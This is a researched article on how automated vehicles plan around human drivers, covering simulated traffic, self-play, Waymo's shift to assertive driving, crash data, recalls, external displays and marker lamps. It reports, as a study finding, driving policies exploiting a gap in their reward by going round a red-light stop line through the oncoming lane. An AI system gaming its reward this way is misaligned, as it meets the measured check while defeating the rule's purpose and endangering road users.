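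During refinement, the planner maximises

$$S(u, \hat Y_i) - \lambda\,\bar d(u, \tau_i),$$

where $S$ is the driving score of plan $u$, $\hat Y_i$ the forecast reaction to manoeuvre $\tau_i$, and $\bar d$ the average distance between the refined plan and that manoeuvre. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero, the vehicle's progress on the hard scenarios rose by 4.0 points, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3. The search had drifted to plans that looked good only because the other cars were still reacting to a different one.

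### Simulated drivers who always brake

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a vehicle could safely get on a road, so developers train policies with simulated drivers. If those drivers always brake, cutting in never causes a crash. In the merge game, the policy then gets 3 points every time it goes, and making the crash penalty larger has no effect because the penalty never applies. On a road where 95% of drivers yield, the same policy would crash in one merge out of twenty.

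The usual culprit is the intelligent driver model, the car-following formula that Chari and colleagues used to predict tailgaters. Its braking term, $a(s^*/s)^2$, compares a driver's gap $s$ with the gap she prefers:

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $s_0$ is her gap when stationary, $T$ the time gap she prefers, $\Delta v$ her closing speed, $a$ her maximum acceleration and $b$ her comfortable braking. With the values that Tang and colleagues use for $s_0$, $T$ and $a$ (4 metres, 2 seconds and 1 m/s²), a driver at 10 m/s wants a gap of 24 metres. If a vehicle cuts in 5 metres ahead of her at the same speed, the formula makes her brake instantly at about 23 m/s², nearly three times the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for a car braking hard. The basic formula has no braking limit or reaction delay, though a simulator can add both.

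*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often train and test a policy against this one model, so a policy can score well by learning the model's quirks. These simulated drivers can also be less cooperative than people. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that they respond only to the car ahead in their lane. At a junction, they may keep to the middle of the lane and drive into the path of a turning vehicle that a person would have let through. A policy trained among them could therefore become too bold when cutting in and too timid when crossing.

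Peng and colleagues replaced these drivers in nuPlan, a standard benchmark, with simulated drivers that had learned to react from data. They then ran the same planners again. These are some of the scores out of 100 on the hard scenarios:

| What controlled the vehicle | Among intelligent-driver-model cars | Among learned drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |
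| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |

Changing the simulated drivers reversed the ranking. PDM-Closed builds its candidate plans with the intelligent driver model, so it may have suited the old traffic unusually well. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed lost only about a point. The replay is the best reason to prefer the new drivers, because if a real person's drive scores below a simple rule-based planner, the simulated traffic is probably unrealistic. But the learned planners and the learned drivers both imitate recorded driving, so the new traffic may suit those planners. The scores don't show which planner would do best among human drivers.

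### Practising on copies

Self-play avoids hand-written drivers by filling the simulator with copies of the policy itself, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The best-known example for driving is Gigaflow, a system published in 2025. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites two Gigaflow results. The system went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in traffic made up of its own copies, and it scored 92 to 99 out of 100 on three sets of test routes in another simulator.

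Copies of a policy can avoid crashing by sharing any convention, so either of the merge game's two stable outcomes works for them, but a policy that has learned one may collide with a person who expects the other. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have been in variants of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that driving is probably not zero-sum. A chess player gains nothing by sharing a convention with the opponent. *SPACeR* (2025) calls the divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

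The August 2026 study by Sisask and colleagues shows how far the conventions can diverge. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy one, and tested 63 conflicts at junctions and roundabouts, with the same policy driving both cars. In each conflict, a car on the main road and a car required to give way would collide if both kept their speed. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, only one outcome changed. The policy's reward had never included a penalty for ignoring those lines, and copies of the policy could avoid collisions without them.

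An automated vehicle could pull out in front of a human driver on the main road, who would not expect to give way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on others' cooperation. They tested a policy among cars controlled by the intelligent driver model, and in about a tenth of the 56 failures they examined, the vehicle moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. In other tests, the vehicle pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the way.

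Distelzweig and colleagues also report that self-play policies adapt to the partners they train with. In scenes with a lot of interaction, their policy scored 59.5 among copies of itself and 38.8 among cars that replayed recorded paths, a drop of 35%. However, PDM-Closed's score dropped by 29% when the traffic changed in the same way, though it had never trained with either kind. Much of the policy's drop may therefore come from replayed cars being harder to drive among, since they don't react to other cars.

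### Human data, awkward drivers and right of way

Researchers have tested the remedies for over-reliance on cooperation only in simulation, with simulated drivers or replayed recordings in place of people. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned in simulation carried over to real-world observations, but handling real images does not show that a system can predict whether a real driver will brake.

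The most encouraging results come from adding a little human driving to self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a network $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers. They then train the policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator:

$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

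Here $L$ is the quantity that training minimises and $o$ is what the vehicle observes. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is large when people often do something that the policy rarely does. The rest of the reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

With 30 minutes of human data, the vehicle was at fault for a collision in 0.7% of test drives, down from 2.1%, and the remaining crashes were milder. The policy cut in less, kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions, and its drives took 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8. But it left the road more often, in 1.4% of drives instead of 0.6%. Ten minutes of data helped less, and 30 hours helped hardly more than 30 minutes.

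In these tests, the other cars replayed recorded paths and so never made room. That is hard on a policy that relies on cooperation, so the improvement suggests that human data reduces this reliance. The tests can't show whether people would understand the vehicle or take advantage of it. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still 2.1 to 2.8%, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far these results carry over to real roads.

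A designer can also make some of the simulated drivers uncooperative. The merge game suggests that a few would be enough. Suppose one driver in ten refuses to yield, and the rest yield if the vehicle goes and hold if it waits. Going then has an expected payoff of 0.7 and waiting has a payoff of 1, so the policy learns to wait. If the payoff for a crash is −2,000, it learns to wait even when only one driver in a thousand refuses. But the policy may then wait for every driver, unless the simulated drivers give some sign of which type they are or respond to probing.

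Replayed cars are the extreme case of drivers who don't cooperate. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained only among replayed cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of drives in that kind of traffic, but did worse among copies of themselves. Training among a mixture of drivers is therefore probably better than training among any single kind.

The way simulated drivers vary matters. Gigaflow gave drivers different reward weights, though *TerraZero* (2026) notes that their vehicles all handled alike. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own way of moving and their own rewards. The Tartu researchers also varied the reward weights, so that some drivers were penalized very little for crashing. Pairs that included at least one such driver made up about 19% of all pairs and 49% of collisions. The policies still came to rely on cooperation, perhaps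 because reckless drivers differ from those who insist on their right of way.

Rewarding a policy for respecting right of way directly addresses the fault seen in Tartu. In the merge game, the simulated driver always yields, so going is worth 3 and waiting is worth 1. A penalty of more than 2 for taking someone else's priority makes the policy wait. The main advantage of this penalty over adding difficult drivers is that it works even if nobody in the simulator refuses to brake. However, programming the simulator to recognise a violation is hard. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a vehicle yielded at a give-way line, although formal right-of-way rules might supply a definition.

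Policies also exploit gaps in such rewards. The Tartu simulator penalised vehicles for crossing a red light's stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the vehicle drove round the line in the oncoming lane.

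## Does assertive driving work better on real roads?

Waymo is one of the few companies that have tried out a driving style at scale on the public, not just on simulated people. Its robotaxis had covered 100 million miles without a driver by late 2025, and the company deliberately made them more assertive that year.

### What timid robotaxis cost

San Franciscans used to know Waymo's cars as the politest on the road. If a driver and a Waymo reached a stop sign at the same moment, the Waymo waited, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). One regular passenger stopped taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. She had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

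Timid driving also delays people outside the vehicle. Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* (2023) describes a reporter's ride in which the vehicle turned left across a lane that had slowed for a pedestrian. Like a planner that keeps clear of other cars, it used a gap it had not created, but it was still turning when traffic started moving again, and other drivers honked. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have also stopped at intersections during a power outage. When traffic lights are out, drivers have to settle among themselves who goes next.

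These are anecdotes, and the crash reports that companies must file don't show how common such stalls are, because a car that only blocks a lane hasn't crashed. The change in 2025 didn't end the stalls. In May 2026, a reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still described Waymos that froze or overreacted at minor obstacles and caused traffic jams.

### Waymo's assertive turn

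Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive vehicles disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

His colleague David Margines gave the San Francisco Chronicle a different reason, which the local news site SFist reported. Margines said that an assertive driver is more predictable because she does what other people on the road expect. He also said that Waymo's data showed the cars had become safer, though SFist had not seen the data. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, took a Chronicle reporter on a ride and pointed out "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness".

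Passengers and other road users noticed the change too. The passenger who had avoided Waymos downtown now found them as agile as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed closer to other cars than a person would. A man on a crosswalk was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A driver saw two Waymos zigzag between lanes in a two-lane tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes.

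Some of this driving broke traffic rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. They could not ticket it because California law did not yet allow citations for a car without a driver. Bindley also heard second-hand of a Waymo that rolled through a stop, though the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

Ludwick would not discuss particular violations, but he said that road rules can conflict. For example, a driver stuck behind a delivery truck is not allowed to cross the double yellow line or to obstruct traffic. A person would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. The company has in effect ranked one rule above another, as the designers of rulebooks propose, but nobody outside Waymo can inspect the ranking.

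Only some of these cases involve influencing other people. At the four-way stop, somebody else probably had to wait longer, and the man on the crosswalk might have hurried if the car had moved a second earlier. The U-turn and the missing signal are ordinary violations that don't depend on anyone making room.

### Assertive is not the same as influence-aware

Waymo's cars may now plan by predicting how human drivers will react to them, and Waymo researchers have published work on conditional prediction, but the cars' behaviour isn't enough to establish this. Companies don't publish their planners' objectives, and several simpler changes would look the same to an observer. For example, engineers could shrink the safety margins, give progress more weight, or train the planner to imitate less patient drivers.

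The push example shows how complete the resemblance can be. The predict-then-plan vehicle assumed that the human driver would keep her speed, and chose a push of 1. Suppose its designers now make it keener to get in, by raising the push it would ideally like from 2 to 3.2. It still assumes $h = 0$, so it maximises

$$-(u-3.2)^2 - u^2,$$

which gives $u = 1.6$. The influence-aware planner chose exactly that push, and the driver slows by 0.8 for either vehicle.

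An influence-aware planner and the retuned vehicle would behave differently only when the human driver cannot respond. If the planner could detect that she was looking at her phone, it would drop its push to 1, while the retuned vehicle would still push by 1.6. An investigator could look for this difference in recordings of similar encounters with attentive and distracted drivers. Finding it would be weak evidence of influence-aware planning at best, because a hand-written rule about distracted drivers could produce it too.

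### Crash rates

The best independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. It was hard to count the same kind of crash for both groups, because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people fail to report about half of all their crashes.

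The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. This left about 22% of 736 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

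| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% |
| Austin (few miles) | +4% |
| Crashes with injuries | −81% |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | −91% |
| Being hit from behind | −40% |

With only 64 crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate of 4.06. Sorting the crashes involved judgement, but the researchers would have had to miss more than two thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for the two rates to be equal. The human average is a less demanding benchmark than it may seem because it includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* points out. However, if the human figure includes freeway driving, the comparison favours people, because freeways usually have fewer crashes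 per mile and Waymo was not yet carrying the public on them.

The data end in 2024, before Waymo's change, so they describe the polite cars. If needless braking and hesitation had been causing many crashes, those cars should have been hit from behind unusually often, but they were hit 40% less often than human drivers. This seems to weaken one argument for the change, that the polite cars were dangerous, but it doesn't rebut Ludwick's complaint that passive cars disrupt traffic.

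In more recent figures, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than its human benchmark (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer). That works out to about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 185 injury crashes where they would have had 1,026. In December 2025, the company's figure for serious-injury crashes was 91%. The improvement since then is too small to credit to assertive driving, because on a benchmark of 58 crashes the difference between 91% and 95% is about two crashes.

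### Why crash rates can't isolate assertiveness

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these vehicles on data from millions of miles, not on a viral video. He is right about overall safety, but a fleet's crash rate reflects everything about its driving and doesn't isolate the effect of assertiveness. Much else changed at Waymo too. The IIHS study covered four cities, and by November 2026 the company operated in 15. It had started public freeway rides a year earlier, and it was running two generations of its driving system.

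Even without those changes, crashes are too rare to reveal a modest effect. Suppose assertive driving raised the crash rate by a tenth, from 1.28 to 1.41 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 1.3 billion miles with each version of the software. Detecting a doubling would take roughly 20 million miles with each. Crash counts can therefore rule out a large increase fairly soon, but they can't show whether assertive driving is slightly safer, as Margines believes, or slightly more dangerous.

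Crash reports may also attribute the harm to the wrong vehicle. If an automated vehicle squeezes in front of a driver and she runs into it, hers is the striking vehicle. If she brakes in time and the car behind hits her, the report may not mention the automated vehicle. Teoh and colleagues' finding that automated vehicles were seldom the striking vehicle is therefore of little help in judging assertive driving. An investigator would need to separate rear-end crashes that followed a merge or lane change by the automated vehicle from those that followed unexpected braking. An increase in the first kind would be evidence against assertive driving, while a decrease in the second would be evidence for it.

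Hard braking by other drivers would be a better measure than crashes, because it is much more common and the vehicle's own sensors can record it. Suppose that in 1% of merges by the old software, the driver behind brakes harder than 3 m/s², the European limit on how hard approaching traffic should have to brake. Detecting an increase to 1.5% would take about 7,700 merges with each version, which a fleet of several thousand cars might collect in a day. If Waymo assigned the two versions at random to cars in the same city, other changes would affect both groups about equally.

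### The freeway ban and the recalls

Regulators acted against Waymo several times in 2026, but most of the incidents had little to do with assertive driving.

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June, after more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The recall covered over 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*), and freeway rides resumed later in the year.

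On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

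Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the second concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. By the end of the month, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep its cars off freeways. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that federal investigators were also looking into incidents with school buses and an injury to a child.

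| What happened | Does it concern interaction with other drivers? |
|---|---|
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No. They failed to recognise or respect a closure |
| A car tried to pass a police traffic break | Yes. The police were using their own cars to slow traffic |
| A car collided after following an officer's directions, when something hid the officer | Only with a person directing traffic |
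| Cars passed stopped school buses with red lights flashing | No. Drivers must stop whatever anyone else does |
| A car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January | No. It involved a pedestrian, and two federal agencies opened investigations |

Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, so that the drivers behind hold back and a stretch of empty road opens ahead. The officer is the leader in the game-theoretic sense and relies on everyone else to follow. The Waymo instead moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Nobody outside the company knows what its planner predicted, but the car did not respond to the officer's influence. Research on influence-aware planners deals almost entirely with the opposite problem of getting other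 people to respond to the car.

The shift toward assertive driving could plausibly have contributed to the problem, because a car that has learned to go around a stopped delivery truck has to tell that truck from a lane closure or a police block. But the DMV's stated reasons are about construction zones, and Waymo didn't mention assertiveness either when it described the recalls. The freeway ban is good evidence that the cars misread unusual road layouts, but it provides very little evidence about whether they should nudge into gaps. Because of the ban, Waymo's driverless cars are no longer gathering evidence about freeway merges, although the company still tests on freeways with trained staff on board.

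### Letting the customer choose

Tesla instead lets the person in the car choose how assertively it drives. In October 2025, it added a profile called "Mad Max" to its Full Self-Driving system, which a human driver must supervise. According to the release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the profile drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. The software can do both without predicting anyone's reaction.

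The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for more information about its Mad Max mode and said that the driver remained fully responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Some drivers had written on social media that the system could exceed the speed limit in this mode. That same month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation of 2.9 million Teslas, with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation covers the whole system, so those numbers are not specific to Mad Max.

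On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no supervising customer to hold responsible, also exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency's summary lists no crashes. The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition. Speeding in a school zone is also a different fault from pushing in on another driver.

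A selectable profile lets customers partly set the weight on other people's losses, and they gain from setting it low. It could also supply some of the missing evidence, since the same cars run the same software at several levels of aggressiveness. Tesla could compare how often drivers behind its cars brake hard under each profile. Customers who pick the Mad Max profile probably drive on different roads and at different times of day from those who don't, so the fairest comparison would be between trips by the same customer on the same route with different profiles.

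## Should a vehicle show its intent by its motion or by a display?

Waymo made its cars more assertive partly to make them easier for other people to predict. A vehicle could also make itself predictable with an external display, such as a light, sign or text that shows what it intends to do. When a vehicle pushes into a gap, the driver behind learns that it is merging, but she also has to brake to avoid hitting it. If the vehicle instead displays the word "merging", she gets the same information and can still choose not to let it in.

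Displays therefore appeal to people who object to vehicles that push. In the merge game, a display helps a lot if the message is "after you". When both sides choose at random, each averages 0.125 points, mostly because both defer. If the vehicle shows "after you" and the driver believes it, she passes first and gets 3 points, and the vehicle gets 1. She has good reason to believe the message, because a vehicle that showed it and then went anyway would probably hit her.

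The message "I'm going" is harder for a human driver to believe, because any vehicle that would benefit from passing first has a reason to display it, including one that would back off if she held her speed. She learns more from a vehicle whose nose is already over the line, since it needs time to move back.

### Legible motion

Motion is legible if an observer can infer its goal early. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) credits Dragan and colleagues with formalising the idea, and notes that legible motion can differ from predictable motion. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups moves predictably if it goes straight there. It moves legibly if it first swings out to the left, away from the other cup. The usual score averages how probable the true goal looks to the observer as the motion unfolds:

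$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0:t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $G^*$ is the true goal, $\xi_{0:t}$ is the motion up to time $t$, and $T$ is the time the motion ends. The weight $f(t)$ falls over time, so a correct guess counts more if it comes early.

For example, suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s has to stop within 30 metres for a pedestrian. It could hold its speed for 1.75 seconds and then brake at 4 m/s², or it could brake at 1.67 m/s² from the start. After one second, it would be travelling at 10 m/s if it brakes late and 8.3 m/s if it brakes early. Suppose the pedestrian initially thinks yielding and not yielding equally likely, expects yielding cars to brake early, and typically misjudges speed by 1 m/s. Her estimate of the probability that the vehicle is yielding rises to 80% if she sees 8.3 m/s and falls to 20% if she sees 10 m/s, although the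 vehicle will stop in both cases. Early braking takes 6 seconds to stop the vehicle instead of 4.25, but if she starts crossing early enough, the vehicle may not have to stop at all.

Stopping short of the line works in a similar way, because a vehicle that meant to go would have no reason to leave the space. A sideways shift can signal either yielding or going first. On a narrow street, a vehicle can move to the kerb to make room for an oncoming car, or to the middle to take that room away. Earlier planners sometimes produced such signals as a by-product of optimisation, such as backing up at a junction. The planner in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) is designed to find them. It tries many end positions and arrival times, plans a motion for each, and models how the vehicle's behaviour will affect a pedestrian's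 decision to cross.

People can misread a vehicle's motion. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites findings that people may have trouble understanding a vehicle that yields by approaching slowly. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) cites evidence that pedestrians often take unexpected motion as erratic or even hostile.

### What people look at now

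The main argument for relying on motion is that people already do. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 encounters between a pedestrian and an approaching vehicle at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. No driver honked, two flashed their lights, and about 4% made a hand gesture, as did about 6% of pedestrians. The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and 27% of pedestrians reported making eye contact to show that they meant to cross.

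The figures for gestures are more reliable than those for eye contact. The observers dropped eye contact from their checklist because they couldn't tell when it had happened, so the figures for it depend on what pedestrians remembered. However, *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, which is based on video of busy traffic, also concludes that eye contact plays no major role.

Lee and colleagues observed roads with a 50 km/h limit, and they expect gestures to be more common on slower streets and in deadlocks. This exception matters because a hand wave is most useful when both sides have stopped and neither can judge the other's intent from its motion.

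### Cars with ghost drivers

Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, tested how people manage when they can't see a driver. A driver hidden in a costume that looked like an empty car seat drove a car labelled "Stanford Autonomous Car" around Stanford's campus. The car had no external display. Cameras recorded 67 people who met it, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 26 believed it was driving itself.

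Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided the car by walking around it. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and briefly started forward again just as people were about to cross. Others hesitated, and one said they had begun to cross but stopped when they saw the car start. People therefore coped well without a visible driver or a display as long as the car's motion was consistent.

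The experiment mostly tested one message, "I'm stopping for you", at a crosswalk where pedestrians had the right of way. People on a Silicon Valley campus may also be unusually relaxed about driverless cars. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) used the same trick on 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians did change their behaviour around the car.

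### Lights, text and projected signs

Some research has found that displays make crossings faster. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) puts the saving in earlier research at about one second per crossing and suggests that this may not justify the cost. The effect was much larger in a Korean government project, where messages projected from the vehicle cut pedestrians' decision time by 3.64 seconds and everyone who saw a yielding message chose to cross, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). People there preferred cyan text to symbols.

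A person can save 3.64 seconds only if they would otherwise have hesitated for at least that long, so the Korean figure probably comes from encounters in which people could infer little about the vehicle's intent from its motion. That would fit the evidence cited in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) that displays are especially useful when a vehicle is moving slowly or its intent is hard to see.

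Several problems have come up in trials:

- **Unclear meaning.** In an earlier experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, people rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal for "I am giving way". They also rated it the best signal for "I will start moving". The 2023 review of interaction models notes that pedestrians understood flashing headlights better than new kinds of light band.
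- **More than one reader.** A vehicle that shows "cross" to one pedestrian also shows it to people it may not have detected. On a road with several lanes, the message covers only the vehicle's own lane, and *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking to study whether displays interfere with how people cross such roads.
- **Too much trust.** People who rely on a display may pay less attention to the vehicle's motion, which is dangerous if the display fails. The Korean result that everyone crossed is good news only if the message is always right.

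The way researchers run these trials probably makes displays look more effective than they are. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment, participants learned from the instructions that a light strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Pedestrians also learned that one of the vehicles would stop. On a street, nobody explains the strip, other people are crossing too, and a mistake can injure someone. Field trials avoid some of these problems. For example, in *On face value* (2025), Large, Harvey and colleagues put face-like displays on a ghost-driver car and studied how pedestrians interacted with it.

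### Drivers in narrow streets and merges

Most of this research is about pedestrians, but drivers usually have less time to read a display. If two cars approach each other at 50 km/h each, the gap between them shrinks by about 56 metres while one driver spends two seconds reading a sign on the other car. A driver beside a merging vehicle sees its side, so she can't read a sign on its front bumper.

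*Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* studies a street narrowed on both sides, where German law gives neither direction priority. It identifies typical sequences of signals for the driver who goes first and the one who goes second, but treats them as preliminary because there had been little research on the situation. *eHMI for All*, one of the few display trials to include drivers, also tested its light strip on drivers turning left.

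The New York junction experiment provides better evidence of how drivers read motion. Drivers hardly needed a sign from the vehicle that never yielded, but a "waiting" sign might have helped those confused by the vehicle that crept forward.

There is even less evidence on displays in merges. A merging vehicle can already show its intent by using its indicator, which every driver understands, by matching its speed to a gap, and by drifting towards the line. A new display would have to convey something these signals don't. It could show a driver who has eased off to make room that the vehicle has detected this and is about to accept the gap, which might stop her from giving up and closing it.

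### Messages that motion can't carry

Motion works well for showing a change already under way, such as slowing down or moving over. People don't have to learn a code, and everyone nearby can see the same movement. Unlike a display, motion can also put pressure on a driver who doesn't want to make room.

Motion is a poor signal once the vehicle has stopped. A stationary vehicle might be waiting for the pedestrian, waiting for a passenger, or stuck, and all three look alike. Motion also can't show what the vehicle will do before it begins, although the leader–follower planner assumes that the driver already knows what the vehicle will do. It is also poor at showing uncertainty. In *Uncertainty on Display*, people found a vehicle's uncertainty easier to see and understand on a display than in its movement, particularly when the vehicle's confidence was low.

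A display is therefore probably most useful in a standoff at low speed. It should describe the vehicle's own action, such as "waiting", which is true for everyone who reads it. It should not tell people to cross, because crossing may be safe for only one of them.

### Marker lamps

Motion also can't reliably show whether a person or software is driving. Marker lamps are meant to do this. SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), the current version of an engineering guideline first issued in 2019, envisages turquoise lamps. Smith reports in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that Mercedes uses them for a system that drives without constant supervision, and that at least one Chinese company has similar lamps on its robotaxis.

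Smith worries that the colour will lose its meaning. In a Chinese shopping mall, he found turquoise lamps on cars with only Level 2 systems, which a human driver must supervise. China has since banned the lamps on passenger cars certified from 27 July 2026, because they break the national rules on colour (Gasgoo, *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards*, 2026). Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) adds that road users had complained about glare. A draft standard published in October would keep the lamps off Level 2 cars, according to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026).

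In October 2026, the US regulator NHTSA proposed allowing vehicles to carry four to eight cyan lamps that signal self-driving mode. The lamps would come on only when nobody in the vehicle is expected to watch the road (Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*). GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working party discussed a first draft of an international regulation the same month, and that the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour.

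The dispute over marker lamps is largely about how other people will react to them. The German motoring club ADAC, in *Marker Lights for Automated Driving*, wants lamps visible from every side so that road users can adapt. In a position paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48*, carmakers object that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads and that people might target marked vehicles. The game-of-chicken argument depends partly on people being able to tell which cars are automated, which a lamp would let them do.

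Chinese evidence is mixed on whether drivers cut in on cars that show the lamps or keep away from them. The Chinese motoring column 热点解码局 (2026) reports in *工信部全面禁用智驾小蓝灯 新认证乘用车须遵守* that a standards institute and a carmaker in China said drivers were cutting in on these cars. But in a Chinese survey of 4,865 people, 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from a marked vehicle, and 72.3% of pedestrians hesitated on seeing one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Some drivers may cut in while others keep away, but neither source shows how often, because the complaint came without counts and the survey was mostly about intentions.

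The lamps in the American proposal are also steady, and a Japanese proposal to the UN group rules out flashing. Steady lamps could show a driver that software is in control, but not whether the vehicle will let her pass.

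## When does influencing a driver become manipulation?

A driver often can't tell why an automated vehicle is edging towards her lane. It may be merging, checking whether she is awake, or trying to slow her down for some other purpose. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, warn that people can see game-theoretic planners as manipulative. Lazar and colleagues, who use such a planner to rearrange traffic, write that optimising the vehicle's reward can "implicitly manipulate" what the human driver does.

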